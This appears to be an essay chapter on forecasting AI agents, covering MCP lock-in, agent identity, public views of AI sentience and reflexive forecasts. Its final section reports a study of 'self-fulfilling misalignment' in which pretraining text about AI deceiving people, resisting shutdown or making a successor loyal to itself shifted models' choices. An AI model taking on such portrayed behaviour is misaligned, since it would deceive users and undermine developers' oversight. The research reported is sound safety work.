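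A standard with an enormous lead had therefore changed in a way that broke existing software. Revising MCP required its maintainers to publish a new version and the main adopters to follow, whereas replacing it would have required thousands of firms to agree on a rival. The release announcement quotes Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others in support (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A standard can be locked in and still change a lot, provided that somebody can coordinate the changes.

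Later changes will probably be smaller. Model Context Protocol (2026) stated in a preview of the release that breaking changes were not meant to be the norm. Its new rules require at least twelve months between the decision to retire a feature and its removal. Jaiswal notes that there was no formal policy before, and that breaking changes could arrive without warning. The maintainers have deliberately made the protocol harder to change because other people now depend on it, which fits what Hughes called momentum.

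MCP, which Anthropic once controlled alone, now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation also oversees OpenAI's format for instructing programming agents, and in August 2026 it took in Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which agents use to find one another and hand over tasks. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) presents this neutral ownership as protection against control by one vendor. Neutral ownership presumably also made MCP safer for Anthropic's rivals to adopt.

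By October, the foundation had 305 member organisations, including a large Canadian bank and the Gates Foundation (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). But membership is a poor measure of influence, because the maintainers do most of the detailed work on the specification. One of MCP's two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra, co-invented it at Anthropic. Organised producers and large customers can take part more easily than scattered users, as Klein and Kleinman would expect.

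Announcements of support are weak evidence of lock-in, as A2A shows. More than 150 organisations back it, but the few agents in the Index that supported it were all on business platforms. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reports that five of 22 AI firms used it in November 2026. A2A does not compete with MCP, because the two do different jobs, but companies still have to make sense of several open protocols. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) describes this as a difficulty in its own right.

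It now looks fairly safe to forecast that at least 25 of 30 leading agents will support MCP in 2028, but much riskier to forecast how MCP will work by then. Anyone who predicted in 2025 that MCP's sessions would become standard would have picked the right protocol but been wrong about its design.

### Where designs are still open

Designs had converged much less on how an agent identifies itself. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents published stable details that websites could use to recognise them, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a site could verify where they came from. Twenty-one agents had no documented default for telling people they were dealing with an AI.

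Progress on connecting agents has not settled how to identify them. *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* (Trent, 2026) describes an unsolved problem that arises when one agent passes a task to another, which then asks a company's system for data. The system has to decide whether the request carries the credentials of the first agent, the second agent or the person who started the task. A retailer or regulator with a strong view on identification could probably still influence the outcome with modest effort, as early adopters could in Arthur's model.

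Companies also publish specifications of how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude cover, among other things, whose instructions take priority. In 2025 OpenAI added principles for agents, including one that they should act within a scope of autonomy the user has agreed to. Anyone may copy either text, so a common specification could spread.

But little locks these documents in. A customer of one company gains almost nothing if another company adopts the same text, and both companies have revised theirs substantially. Businesses are more likely to come to depend on particular rules. Once thousands of them have built products on the assumption that their instructions outrank a user's in certain matters, reversing that order would break the products. The wording of the specifications is therefore likely to change often, and the rules that outside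 businesses rely on much less.

### Lock-in below the product

A design can also prevail because it suits equipment that people built for another purpose. Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) describes how an idea can succeed because it fits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than other ideas.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. The methods for training networks with many layers existed by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors handled the necessary calculations slowly, an obstacle the perceptron's supporters had also faced in the 1960s. Researchers later found that graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games, suited neural networks. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team did comparable work with two processor cores and four graphics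 chips.

Chip designers optimise for the calculations that today's networks use, which makes a different kind of network look slow even if it would do well on chips designed for it. Hooker estimated in 2020 that a new generation of chip took two or three years and $30–80 million to develop. Few people will spend that much on an idea that remains untested because nobody has built the chip for it.

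Nearly all the agents in the Index use models from the same three families, so competition among them provides little evidence about designs that would need another kind of model. By 2028, approval screens and spending limits will probably vary more than the underlying models.

Something similar happened to MCP, whose sessions worked badly with the load balancers that distribute traffic among web servers. The maintainers changed the protocol to suit the load balancers. When a new design conflicts with an older layer on which many other services depend, the new design usually changes. Forecasters can use this pattern because they can inspect the older layer in advance. An engineer who knew how large websites distribute traffic could have predicted in 2025 that sessions would become a problem, without knowing who would take part in the negotiations.

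### What if switching becomes cheap?

Software is much easier to replace than a railway or a chip factory. A company can support two protocols at once, whereas adopters in Arthur's model must choose one technology and keep it. Nine of the agents in the Index let customers choose among models from several providers, so a business can change the model without changing the agent. MCP's developers updated its main software kits on the day of the new release, and they expected most developers to migrate with little work unless their programs relied on sessions.

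Programming agents could make it even easier to work across different formats. If an agent can write a reliable translator between two formats in an afternoon, it matters much less which format other people use. In Arthur's model, this means each earlier adoption adds less to a format's appeal. If that gain falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the lead needed for lock-in rises from 10 to 96, and lock-in from a level start takes 9,216 adoptions on average instead of 100. Most software markets change radically long before that many organisations have chosen. If a format did win, the outcome would also depend much more on what the majority prefers and less on who happened to choose first.

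This is the best reason to doubt that the agent designs of 2026 will last. It applies mainly when the work of switching consists of writing code. A bank that moves its agents to another protocol also has to repeat its security review, retrain staff and renegotiate contracts. An AI system can help with the paperwork, but it can't make the bank's partners accept the new format.

AI-written code may strengthen the leading designs. Programming agents learned from existing code, and they may default to its most common format unless told otherwise. If so, each new program in that format makes the next generation of agents more likely to use it too. Researchers could measure this by giving agents tasks for which several formats work equally well and recording which ones they choose.

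Lower programming costs should therefore weaken lock-in soonest where one company can switch by itself, such as in its choice of model. An early lead may still determine the design for many years when others must agree to the switch, as with the record that proves a customer authorised a purchase.

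## Can the social meaning of AI agents be predicted?

Companies have largely agreed on how agents connect to tools, but there is much less agreement about what an agent is. In *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults in February which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer at 29%, compared with 8% for robots and science fiction. Fewer than 3% named agents. Many people may therefore have no settled view of agents yet, and specialists who do have one disagree with one another.

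### What people take agents to be

Companies that sell agents often present them as workers. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle mention Google's announcement of a "new agentic era" and Sam Altman's claim that agents would join the workforce as virtual employees. If an agent is a kind of employee, it makes sense to give it its own account and credentials and to judge it by how long it can work without supervision.

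In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, whose effects took decades to spread because organisations adapt slowly. They reject the idea that AI is a new kind of being and expect people to control it by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes. These controls favour agents with narrow permissions and good records of what they did.

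Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute builds on work with Alison Gopnik and James Evans, and compares the models to libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which also condense more information than any one person could handle. In their view, someone who consults a language model is dealing with the many people who wrote its training text, though it feels like dealing with a machine. Designers who accepted this view would help users trace answers to their sources, and warn them when a question was too unusual for the model to handle well. The view fits a model that answers questions better than it fits an agent that places orders, because a retailer still has to decide whether to admit the agent, even if the agent only condenses what people have written.

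Other people use AI for company. In May 2026 Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had significant social or emotional interactions with AI. Of 1,000 such users, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, 36% agreed that AI cared about their well-being, and 38% said they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer use it. These users have reason to want a product that remembers them and keeps the same personality.

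Some philosophers and AI researchers think that AI systems could come to have experiences, and therefore interests of their own. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) reports that most experts see little or no evidence of consciousness in current chatbots. People who take the possibility seriously favour testing AI systems for signs of distress and designing them to report honestly on any inner states they have.

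The same feature can look good under one interpretation and bad under another. If an agent is a tool, refusing an instruction is a fault, but if it can suffer, refusing might protect it. Pinch and Bijker found this interpretive flexibility in the bicycle. People may settle on one interpretation at different times for different uses of AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that people tend to support AI where it helps an expert, as in medical diagnosis, and to distrust it where it replaces human judgement or threatens civil liberties. A forecaster should therefore ask separately how people will interpret each kind of AI, such as a shopping agent or a companion.

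### Who decides that something is an agent?

AI researchers usually treat agency as a property that a model can have more or less of. Timaite and Castelle argue that people attribute agency to one another, and sometimes to machines, when they interact. They compare six definitions of an agent from the 1990s with an account from linguistic anthropology that divides agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the ability to control one's behaviour, shape it to a purpose and anticipate how others will react. Accountability means that other people praise or blame the agent and regard it as having rights and duties. All six definitions included control, but only one included any form of accountability, which was an expectation that agents would return favours.

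On this account, something becomes an agent when people treat it as answerable for what it does. Whether people do so can vary while the technology stays the same. Timaite and Castelle cite an experiment with ChatGPT after which some participants described the chatbot in terms that fit an agent and others did not.

The makers of agents could gain a great deal if people blame the software, because those people may then not blame the company that sold it. Timaite and Castelle warn that legal personhood for AI would lead to "agency washing", in which companies escape liability this way. The public might be receptive to blaming the software. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024, and strong majorities of both groups thought that an AI system with subjective experience should be held accountable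 for its actions. So far, the Canadian tribunal and the Californian legislature have both refused to let blame shift to the software.

Timaite and Castelle go too far when they call talk of increasing agency "nonsensical". Programming agents now work for longer without supervision than they did in 2025, and researchers can measure this without deciding whether anyone should blame the agents. Timaite and Castelle also all but guaranteed that 2025 would not be "the year of the AI agent", because it would seem absurd to expect an agent to answer for its mistakes or return a gift. That forecast was wrong if agency means the ability to work without supervision, since companies were selling at least 30 prominent agents by the end of the year. It held up better for agency in the social sense, because hardly anyone expected these agents to return gifts.

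Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) also depend on what people value. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that each definition includes a judgement about which abilities are worth having. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Mustafa Suleyman, who later headed Microsoft's AI division, proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should be able to enter an average American home and make coffee. A company that adopted Suleyman's test would build agents that trade and sell, while Wozniak's test would require a robot.

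Many definitions also equate intelligence with the ability to achieve a given goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that this encourages developers to build agents that pursue their designers' goals efficiently but cannot question them. If intelligence included judging which goals are worthwhile, an agent that objected to a bad instruction would count as more advanced. Most definitions and tests also cover only a single system working alone, so they reveal little about how it will behave among people and other agents. A forecaster can use such definitions as early evidence of what a company will try to build, though the company may end up selling something else.

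### How well can anyone forecast public opinion?

Surveys give very different impressions of how many people think AI is sentient, partly because their questions differ. In late 2021, about 18% of Americans surveyed by the Sentience Institute, a research group, said that sentient AI already existed, according to *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, 2022). Dreksler and colleagues asked for a probability, and the median member of the public put the chance at 5%. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a study in which most Americans allowed at least some possibility that language models were conscious. All these figures could be correct, so a forecast about belief in AI minds must specify the survey question.

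Answers to the AIMS questions about whether AI is or could be sentient have hardly changed. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 17% of 1,099 Americans thought in late 2024 that sentient AI existed. The share who thought it possible was 35% in both 2021 and 2024, although OpenAI released ChatGPT in between. A 2021 prediction that lifelike chatbots would soon convince people that AI was sentient would have been wrong, at least until the end of 2024. These surveys don't show the growing public readiness to attribute consciousness to AI that *AI and Consciousness* describes. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI did grow, from 58% to 66%.

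Pauketat and colleagues also put the 2024 questions to 1,510 people on Prolific, a website that recruits participants for studies. Only 11% thought sentient AI existed, and 57% supported a ban. The researchers could not reliably explain the differences by age, politics or experience with AI, so correcting for those differences would be hard.

The first AIMS survey also directly tested forecasters. In March 2022, before the Sentience Institute published the results, between 30 and 47 users of the forecasting site Metaculus predicted the answers to each of five questions.

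| Statement | Median forecast | Survey result |
|---|---|---|
| AI could ever be sentient | 39% | 35% |
| AI may harm future generations | 66% | 69% |
| There should be a global ban on developing sentience in AI | 24% | 58% |
| Sentient AI should have legal rights | 15% | 37% |
| The welfare of AI is one of the world's most important social issues | 4% | 30% |

The forecasters were good at predicting whether people thought AI could be sentient or harmful, but bad at predicting what people wanted done about it. The survey may account for part of the error. It is hard to believe that 30% of Americans really consider the welfare of machines one of the world's most important issues, and people often agree with statements they have barely thought about. The results also exclude people with no opinion. Including them would reduce support for legal rights to about 32%, still more than twice the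 forecast.

The survey's own researchers did only somewhat better. They gave 80% ranges for 77 results, and 53 (69%) fell inside. Of the rest, 18 were higher than they expected and six were lower. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) cautions that a similar Sentience Institute survey about factory farming failed to replicate, and notes that polls on AI sentience come mostly from the United States and Britain.

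Longer forecasts are more speculative. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025 about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median expert gave a 40% chance that someone would create one by 2040. About 50 of the experts also predicted public opinion ten years after the first digital mind, assuming one is created. Their median forecasts were that 60% of citizens would believe digital minds existed, 50% would support giving them basic protection from harm, and 30% would support giving them civil rights such as self-ownership.

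The experts disagreed most about politics. Their median estimate of the chance that digital minds' rights would become one of the five most contentious issues in the United States was 37.5%, but the middle half of the answers spanned almost 59 percentage points. Caviola and Saad caution that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. The forecasts also apply only if a digital mind exists. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* describes four scenarios, based on whether AI is conscious and whether people believe it is. In the two scenarios where the public is wrong, people could grant rights to systems that feel nothing or deny them to systems that suffer. Caviola and Saad's forecasts cover only the second mistake.

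It looks easier to predict which protections for AI systems people will support most than how much support each will get. Dreksler and colleagues found more support for protecting AI systems that have subjective experience than for giving them civil and political rights, and the experts expected the same pattern. Several experts also compared the issue to the treatment of animals, since many people condemn factory farms but still eat what they produce. Correct forecasts of opinion might therefore predict behaviour poorly.

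### What people say about products that don't exist yet

Design researchers can ask people about specific products before anyone builds them. For *Futuring Social Assemblages* (2026), Wang, Gao and colleagues recruited 24 students from an online graduate programme in computer science. Twelve helped explore how AI could support their social lives. The researchers then drew 15 storyboards, one for each combination of five relationship stages, from collecting personal data to reflecting on how things went, and three levels of AI ability. In one, the AI predicts which new acquaintance will turn out best. Eighteen participants, including six of the first twelve, discussed the storyboards in interviews of one to two hours.

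Many participants liked the idea of an AI that would soften their messages or sort through invitations, but they disliked the idea of other people using one with them. Several said they would be less likely to answer a message if they knew AI had written it, because it showed no effort. One participant worried about being out with friends and wondering whether their AI was analysing the conversation. Another expected to use such products anyway, because "most of the people are using it" and anyone who refused would be left out.

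The participants were at ease with technology and wanted more online contacts, so their reactions don't show what most people would think. But the study identifies a group that customer surveys miss, people who receive an AI's messages or appear in its data without having chosen to use it. Winner had criticised constructivists for overlooking such people. The study also suggests that a product could spread among people who dislike its effects, in which case forecasts based on what people say they want would be misleading.

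### How meanings change products and laws

Suleyman (2025), in *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, argued that "we must build AI for people; not to be a person." He feared that many people would believe in conscious AI so strongly that they would campaign for AI rights, welfare and even citizenship. In passages that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Suleyman asked developers to minimise the signs of consciousness and to build AI that always presents itself as AI and never claims to feel shame or jealousy, to suffer, or to want to live independently of people.

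Rules about what an AI says are fairly easy to write, but the other signs of consciousness are harder to remove. Rossi, quoted by IBM, pointed out that developers may add natural language, memory and empathy because each is useful, and that together they make an AI seem conscious. A company could therefore stop its AI from saying "I feel" and still sell a product that users treat as a person. Some experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad noted that current training often discourages AI systems from claiming to have experiences. The survey's median estimate was that only 14% of AI systems built for conversation would systematically make such claims falsely.

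Suleyman's approach also has a drawback if he is wrong about AI. A system trained to deny having feelings will deny them whether or not it has any, so its denials aren't evidence either way. Anthropic has taken the possibility of AI welfare more seriously. Caviola and Saad report that it assesses its models' welfare and has a research programme on the subject. In August 2025 it also let two of its Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly as a precaution in case the models have interests. Dreksler and colleagues note that Suleyman has called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous". Two companies with similar technology therefore disagree about what it is and how to design it.

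Legislators have mostly addressed AI companions through child protection. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, whose chatbots he had talked to for months, and other families later sued too. In November 2025, the company stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors of this at least every three hours, and have a procedure for conversations about suicide.

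Disclosing that a chatbot is an AI probably won't be enough to stop people from treating it as a friend. The questions in the Elon survey were about "AI", so participants who called their chatbot a friend presumably knew it was one. Age limits and rules on how a product responds to distress are likely to have more effect, because they don't depend on correcting a mistaken belief.

Some American states have also ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and Utah in 2024. Both laws also deny personhood to animals and parts of the natural environment, which suggests that legislators were at least as concerned about campaigns to give rivers and lakes legal rights as about AI. Ohio's House Bill 469, proposed in 2025, would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient, which could settle how courts treat them but not whether they feel anything.

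### Which meanings can be forecast?

Many people will very likely keep treating responsive systems as social partners. They can do this without believing that AI is conscious, and the features that encourage it are also useful for ordinary work. Farrell and Shalizi note that people have long spoken of bureaucracies, nations and even markets as if they were intelligent agents, although none of these can hold a conversation. A forecaster could reasonably expect a repeat of the Elon survey in 2028 to find that at least a quarter of American adult internet users have social or emotional interactions with AI.

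The forecast depends on using the same survey, because Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that only one in ten adults used chatbots for emotional support. The forecast also doesn't imply that AI will replace other people, since 59% of the companion users in the Elon survey preferred conversations with friends or family, and 11% preferred their AI.

Being close to a chatbot does not reliably lead people to favour rights for it. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* describes a September 2025 survey of 353 people who had used AI for mental-health or emotional support. Among them, 38% thought some very advanced AIs should have limited rights, 8% thought advanced AIs should eventually have rights similar to those of humans, and 34% wanted no rights for any AI. Since even these users are divided, a forecaster cannot infer the legal status of AI from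 the popularity of AI companions.

The legal status of AI agents is easy to predict in the short term. Timaite and Castelle think full personhood is unlikely soon, and lawyers seem to agree. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* cites a survey of more than 500 American law professors in which just over 6% counted any AI systems as persons under the law. It would be surprising if an American state recognised an AI agent as a legal person by the end of 2028.

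The longer term is much harder to predict, partly because AI systems could gain legal status in two ways. Legislators could protect them because they believe the systems can suffer, or make an agent a legal person because it is convenient for business, as they did with companies. The first route depends on a scientific question that may never have an agreed answer. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* cites another survey, in which just over a third of 500 law professors saw a reasonable legal basis for letting sentient AI bring a case to court. The second route depends on whether companies would gain from it and their customers and insurers would accept it.

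Moral status is even harder to predict, because people may disagree about it even if they accept the same evidence. Dreksler and colleagues found both researchers and the public divided on whether to protect the welfare of AI systems for the systems' own sake, even on the assumption that the systems had subjective experience.

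## What happens when a forecast changes what people build?

A reflexive forecast alters the outcome it describes because people, including those whose choices it predicts, read it and act on it. If a respected analyst forecasts that nearly every leading agent will support the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2028, an undecided firm may choose MCP for that reason. If the analyst forecasts that most shopping agents will soon spend money without asking, legislators may pass a law to stop them.

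The sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined a solvent bank that fails in 1932 because depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. The rumour was false at first, but anyone who spread it can now cite the failed bank as proof. Merton contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not depend on what astronomers predict. He also thought two countries could cause a war by believing it inevitable and arming for it. Fisher and Severini criticise a similar belief, that AI is inevitable.

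Merton called the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy a "suicidal prophecy", one that fails because people respond to it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts a clear road, which then fills up as drivers switch to it.

It is hard to tell a self-fulfilling forecast from one that was simply correct. A bank that was predicted to fail may have failed because it was insolvent, not because of the prediction. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) therefore asks whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. He also calls a prophecy self-fulfilling only if some of the people involved misunderstand what is happening. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they know this, so Biggs calls it a convention. By his standard, firms that knowingly choose MCP because they expect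 others to are also following a convention, though a forecaster still has to account for how those expectations affect the outcome.

### Can a published forecast be accurate?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reactions of this kind made economic forecasting impossible. A forecaster who corrects a forecast for people's reaction has to publish the corrected version, and people will react to that too. In 1954 Herbert Simon showed that an accurate public forecast can still exist for elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed the same for prices.

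Let *p* be the published forecast of a design's market share, and *f*(*p*) the share that results once people have read it. The forecast is accurate if *p* = *f*(*p*), which makes *p* a fixed point of *f*. At least one fixed point exists if *f* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. A share must lie between 0 and 1, so *f*(*p*) − *p* is at least zero when *p* = 0 and at most zero when *p* = 1. This difference is also continuous, so it must equal zero somewhere in that range.

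Suppose 20% of retailers would adopt a payment format even if an analyst predicted that nobody would, and each percentage point in the forecast persuades another 0.6% of retailers. A forecast of *p* then leads to adoption of *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*. Setting this equal to *p* gives 0.4*p* = 0.2, so the accurate forecast is 50%. An analyst who ignored the reaction and forecast 20% would see 32% of retailers adopt the format. Forecasting 32% would lead to 39.2%, and forecasting 39.2% to about 43.5%, so repeated corrections would approach 50%.

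The analyst doesn't need to go through these corrections. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied to a philosopher who thought their result depended on the corrections converging. To see why it doesn't, suppose that publishing a forecast *p* leads to a share of *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*. A forecast of 20% leads to a share of 80%, a corrected forecast of 80% leads to 20%, and the corrections alternate between the two forever. But an analyst who knew the function could have published 50% first and been right.

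More than one forecast can be accurate when adoption jumps at some forecast level. Suppose most retailers will adopt the format only if they expect at least half of the market to do so. If the forecast *p* is below 50%, 20% of retailers adopt the format, and otherwise 80% do. Forecasts of 20% and 80% would both come true. An analyst with enough influence could bring about either outcome by forecasting it, so a perfect record would not be evidence of insight into retailers' needs.

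A jump in the other direction can make every possible forecast wrong. Suppose 80% of shopping agents will buy without asking if the law allows it, but legislators will pass a law that reduces the share to 20% if they read a forecast of at least 50%. Any published forecast below 50% then leads to a share of 80%, and any other forecast leads to 20%, so none is accurate. The least inaccurate forecast is 50%, which is wrong by 30 percentage points.

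This last problem arises because all the legislators react at the same threshold. If states had different thresholds, the share might fall smoothly as the forecast rose. If it followed *f*(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.6*p*, for example, a forecast of 50% would be accurate. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) makes a related distinction between "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Retailers choosing a common format are mostly trackers. Palacio-Vera concludes that when everyone in a group is a tracker, the main obstacle to a correct public forecast is that people may not believe the forecaster.

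An accurate forecast may exist without anyone being able to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole response, including how far people will believe the forecast. In the payment example, if half the retailers ignore the analyst and behave as if the forecast were zero, the response becomes 0.2 + 0.3*p*. A forecast of 50% would then lead to a share of only 35%, and the accurate forecast would be about 29%. Jordan (1980) also showed, in *On the predictability of economic events*, that when the future is uncertain, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

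### Software that learns from its own effects

Many predictions now come from software that companies regularly retrain. An app store, for instance, might predict which AI agent each customer will like and list that agent first. Customers often choose whatever is at the top, and the store then trains its next model on their choices. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of such feedback, in which a prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts.

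Their central concept is the stable point. Suppose θ is a model's settings and *D*(θ) is the data that result when people use the model. The settings θ* are stable if no other settings would have a lower average error on *D*(θ*). A company that has reached a stable point can retrain its model on new data and get the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a single stable point under conditions that involve three numbers:

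- ε limits how far the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit.
- γ is the least curvature of the error, which measures how sharply the error rises as the settings move away from the best ones. It must be greater than zero.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change as the settings or the data change.

Retraining converges if ε is less than γ/β, and each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If a company measures its error by squaring the difference between forecast and result, γ and β are both 2. In the payment example ε is 0.6, so after each round the forecast is 0.6 times as far from 50% as before, which gives the sequence 20%, 32%, 39%, 44%. For *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, ε is 1, which is just too large, and the forecasts alternate. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may still converge, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction*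 (2026), a survey of the field, confirms that convergence is not guaranteed. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports similar stability results for language models.

A stable model can still be a bad one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the company sees only data that its own model helped to create. They also note that a company can make its predictions more accurate either by learning what people want or by steering them towards choices that are easier to predict. An app store that always lists the same agent first could make excellent predictions while hiding an agent that customers would prefer. The store couldn't detect this from sales figures alone. It would have to change the order for some customers and compare the results, much as Salganik and his colleagues did when they reversed a popularity ranking of songs.

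### Engineers who plan around a forecast

The best-known example of a self-fulfilling forecast in technology is Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a computer chip will double every year or two. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines* (1996), argues that such trends persist partly because engineers expect them to. His most detailed evidence is about supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the industry broadly agreed on how fast speeds would rise, such as tenfold every five years, and designers used these estimates to judge how fast their next machine had to be to match its competitors.

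The expected improvement in components determined part of the architecture of one supercomputer, the ETA10. Its designer told MacKenzie that he had decided the machine had to be ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert told him to expect about a fourfold improvement from better components, so he got the remaining factor of 2.5 by having several processors work in parallel.

The forecast also limited the speeds designers aimed for. A faster machine would have cost more and been more likely to fail, and few supercomputers sold for more than $20 million. MacKenzie thinks designers and their managers used the expected rate to judge how much risk was reasonable. His evidence is thinner for the rest of the industry, since he had not yet interviewed Seymour Cray, its most famous designer, or the designers of the Japanese machines.

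Moore's law was a series of different forecasts, as Mollick (2006) shows in *Establishing Moore's Law*. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on the chips with the lowest cost per component would double every year for at least ten years. In 1975 he changed the rate to about every two years, starting around 1980, because he thought a new kind of memory chip would leave little room for cleverer circuit design. That chip failed because natural background radiation disturbed it. Growth still slowed to the rate he had predicted, but almost immediately and for a different reason.

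Mollick concludes that revisions made the law look more accurate than it was, but he accepts that the industry came to use it for planning. Applying Biggs's test would require knowing how quickly chips would have improved if Moore had never published. They would surely have improved, because smaller components were cheaper and customers wanted more of them. No forecast could have made the number of components on a chip double every month, but Moore's plausibly helped firms coordinate. Makers of chip-making equipment could prepare for the same date as their customers, and nobody wanted to be a generation late.

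The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described how promises about a technology become requirements. Researchers promise that a technology will be able to do something, and funders and managers give them money on that basis. The researchers must then deliver it, and competitors feel they must pursue it too. Something similar could happen with shopping agents. If enough companies tell investors that agents will soon buy without supervision, their engineers will have to build spending limits and proofs of authorisation, and a design that always asks for approval will look unfinished.

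Critics of the AI industry make a similar argument about superintelligence. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that forecasts of its arrival attract investors, draw researchers into the companies building large models and persuade governments to put off regulation. O'Sullivan argues that this leaves other approaches to AI, such as systems that can explain their decisions, short of money and staff. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, also argues that talk of artificial general intelligence sustains investment and gives governments an excuse not to act.

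Forecasts probably affect where money goes, but neither source establishes how much. Investors also had a more ordinary reason to back large models, which kept improving as companies spent more on them. People may fund a design because of a forecast, but believing the forecast doesn't make the design work, as some of the critics' own examples show. O'Sullivan notes that since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades, and the early promises did not come true on time. The AI Now Institute recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, in which the US government spent a billion dollars on AI and failed by its own standards.

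### When writing about AI becomes training data

Forecasts about AI can also affect AI systems without persuading any engineer or investor. The text used in pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, contains a lot of discussion of AI. If that discussion often describes AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down, a model may learn to behave the same way when it plays the part of an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means a tendency to act against what the system's developers or users intend.

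In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues carried out the first controlled test of this idea. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained one on ordinary web text, and another on that text with most discussion of AI removed, along with unflattering portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. The remaining two learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The invented documents included news reports, research papers and science fiction.

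The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios and asked them to choose between a good and a bad action in each. Claude Opus 4.5 had written the scenarios from texts about AI safety, including *AI 2027*, a well-known account of how AI might escape human control. In one scenario based on it, an AI must choose whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, which came from articles and similar material. The researchers held back the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to test whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents didn't cover.

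| Text about AI in training | Bad choices, article scenarios | Bad choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Unlike the history of Moore's law, this experiment passes Biggs's test, because the researchers changed the text and observed what followed. Adding examples of good behaviour had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the textbook scenarios. Adding examples of bad behaviour raised the rate by only six points on the article scenarios and had no effect on the others.

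Tice and colleagues gave all four models a simple version of the further training that teaches commercial models to be helpful and safe. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. But the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour also ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. When they added such stories only towards the end of pretraining, however, some of the harm lasted.

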